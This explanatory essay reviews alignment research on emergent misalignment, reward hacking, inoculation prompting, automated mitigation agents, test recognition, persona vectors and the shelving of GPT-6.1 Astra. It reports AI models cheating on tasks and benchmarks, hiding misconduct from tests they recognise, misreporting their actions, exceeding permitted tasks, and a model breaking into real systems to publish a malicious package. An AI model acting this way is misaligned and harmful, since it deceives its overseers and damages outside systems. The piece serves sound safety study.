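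The researchers saw something similar when they rewarded cheating on programming tasks. The original model's cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models learned to cheat too. Monitoring systems flagged a smaller share of the character-trained models' cheating than of the original model's. This makes it harder to confirm a disposition by reading a model's explanations, because character training may teach a model what a respectable explanation sounds like.

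Some of the character survived, as the character-trained models still cheated less than the original on written tasks unlike the programming ones. Khursheed and colleagues also cite conflicting results from other researchers. Some trained traits persisted through later harmful training, but in another study a small fraction of conflicting examples erased the effect. Khursheed's group also found that giving reasons for the rules made little difference, which seems to contradict the findings of Li's group. But Khursheed's group justified every rule by American interests, and better reasons might have worked better.

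### Narrow training with wide effects

The spread of one bad habit to others is called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the experiment by Betley and colleagues that made the effect well known. They trained language models to write code with security holes, then asked them general questions. The models, especially GPT-4o and the programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers unrelated to code.

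The effect did not appear when the researchers trained models on secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as educational. In the second case the models still learned to write insecure code, so the apparent reason for writing it seems to have mattered, as the stated reason for liking cheese did in Li's experiment. In November 2025 Anthropic similarly reported that models that learned reward hacking went on to other kinds of misconduct. Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way the developers did not intend, such as making a program pass its tests without working properly.

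In one remedy, inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes it afterwards. This may help because training on a word raises its score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. If a word belonging to the unwanted behaviour has a probability of 0.1, this factor is 0.9. If the instruction has already raised the probability to 0.9, the factor is only 0.1, and the training changes the model much less.

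Two papers from October 2025 are named after the method, inoculation prompting. One of them, *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment*, includes a harmless demonstration. The researchers had training answers that were both playful and brief, and wanted to teach a model only the playfulness. They asked for brief answers during training, and when they later removed that request, the model kept nearly all the playfulness and hardly any of the brevity.

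The other, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), subtitled "Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time", applied the method to insecure code. The inoculated models no longer showed broad misconduct under ordinary instructions, so a test that used only those instructions would have missed that they had still learned it. Telling a model that it was evil easily brought the misconduct back. Telling it that it wrote insecure code also brought it back to some degree, and even an instruction to write secure code had some effect.

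The method also depends on finding an instruction that works. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that the instructions often failed to produce the unwanted behaviour, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests. By the calculation above, such an instruction leaves p low and gives little protection. Khursheed and colleagues cite work in which documents describing reward hacking as acceptable did not prevent wider misconduct once a model learned to do it.

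### Automated repair of measured failings

Developers can now quickly reduce a failing if they have a good test for it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten failings of small models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and power seeking. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, looked at the scores and tried again.

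The score for each failing combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed, so an improvement from 0.4 to 0.7 counts as 0.5. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 0.6 of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 0.4 but the geometric mean is 0, so an agent could not score well if it neglected one of the benchmarks.

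According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failing. For all ten failings, the leading method also improved performance on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When the researchers let agents optimise only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Tryon's rat experiments had suggested the same problem with relying on a single maze.

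The best automated methods also beat the best proposals from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failings for which people made proposals. The comparison favored the agents, because people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The check for lost abilities was weak. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but still passed because the check could reliably catch only larger drops. The researchers running the study caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance.

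In a final experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet had raised the model's score on a behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet had used the same audit to choose its method, so the 65% is probably too high. The researchers did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, an important omission given Khursheed's results. Agents of this kind can also do little about a failing that no benchmark measures.

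### Tests that a model can recognise

Even a good benchmark may mislead if the model can tell that it is in a test. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported that training had reduced models' covert actions, but that the trained models also recognised tests more often. Khursheed and colleagues note that later training for ability weakened the improvement only slightly. Still, it is hard to say how much of the improvement would appear outside a test.

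Suppose a model acts covertly in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1%, or 8.2%. If training does nothing except teach it to recognise four fifths of them, the measured rate falls by about two thirds, to 2.8%, even though the model's behaviour with users has not changed. Some punished children similarly learn to hide what they do, but the measured rate would fall even if the model did not intend to deceive anyone.

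Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In an assessment of four incidents, Anthropic describes Claude models breaking into real systems during security exercises. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything was simulated, while publishing a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

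Anthropic at first accepted that explanation. It later decided it had relied too heavily on what the model said it believed. When its researchers reran the episode from various points with clearer signs that the network was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the earlier events, were much more likely to see that it came from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue with the task.

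Tests before release had not revealed a problem this serious, and Anthropic had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave some signs of being simulated and others of being real. Its later search of 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as bad. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million, but that rate is a poor measure of the model's disposition because few of the other runs could have offered the same opportunity. In a replica of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

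Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. They always stated first that the environment was simulated, which was true of the replica. They might behave better in a real network, or they might mistake it for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. A simulation cannot easily settle this, because even if it were more convincing, the tester would still have to guess whether the model believed it was real.

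### Reading a trait from inside

A persona vector offers a partial way round the problem, because it measures what happens inside the model. While a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how researchers can turn these into a measure of a trait. They collect activations while the model displays the trait and while it does not, then subtract one average from the other:

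v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the averages are (3, 1) with flattery and (1, 1) without it. Their difference, the vector v, is (2, 0), so only the first number distinguishes flattery. The first number of a new activation, (2.8, 5), is much closer to the flattering average than to the other. A developer could watch for activations like this during training, or subtract a multiple of v from the activations to make the model less flattering.

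Fox breeders had no such way to read a disposition, and researchers can use it without knowing how the model produces flattery. But they first have to name the trait and get the model to display it. If all the examples of dishonesty come from a model playing a liar, the vector may measure role-play and miss real deception. As with the foxes' hormones, researchers would also have to show that the reading predicts behavior better than observation does.

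Changing the activations is not always reliable either. Maiya's group found that it could produce exaggerated and sometimes incoherent answers, and a judging model judged the character-trained versions more coherent in 78% to 94% of comparisons. Anthropic also examined activations after its security incidents. Those in Mythos 5 were only weak evidence that the model's statements might sometimes be more confident than its internal state or inconsistent with it. This evidence was useful alongside the reruns, but Anthropic could not have reached its conclusion from the activations alone.

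### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Behavioural tests can still give a developer enough reason to stop a release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. Astra sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and it went beyond its permitted tasks without checking first.

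OpenAI had made progress on a different trait. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said Astra was less prone to "model laziness", such as giving up when a task became hard. OpenAI has not published evidence that one result caused the other, though a model that never gives up may also persist past the limits of its instructions. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that Astra did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but does not identify them or give the scores.

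OpenAI did not need to understand Astra's motives to make this decision. A model that misreports its work in a test has shown that it can, but one that reports honestly may only have lacked a reason to misreport. Astra's failure could still be misleading if it treated the test as a game, but a developer who delays a release because of a misleading failure loses much less than one who wrongly trusts a passed test.

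OpenAI plans to keep Astra's underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. If that training includes situations much like the two evaluations Astra failed, passing them later will be weak evidence that the problem is gone, as passing blackmail evaluations was for Claude Sonnet 4.5.
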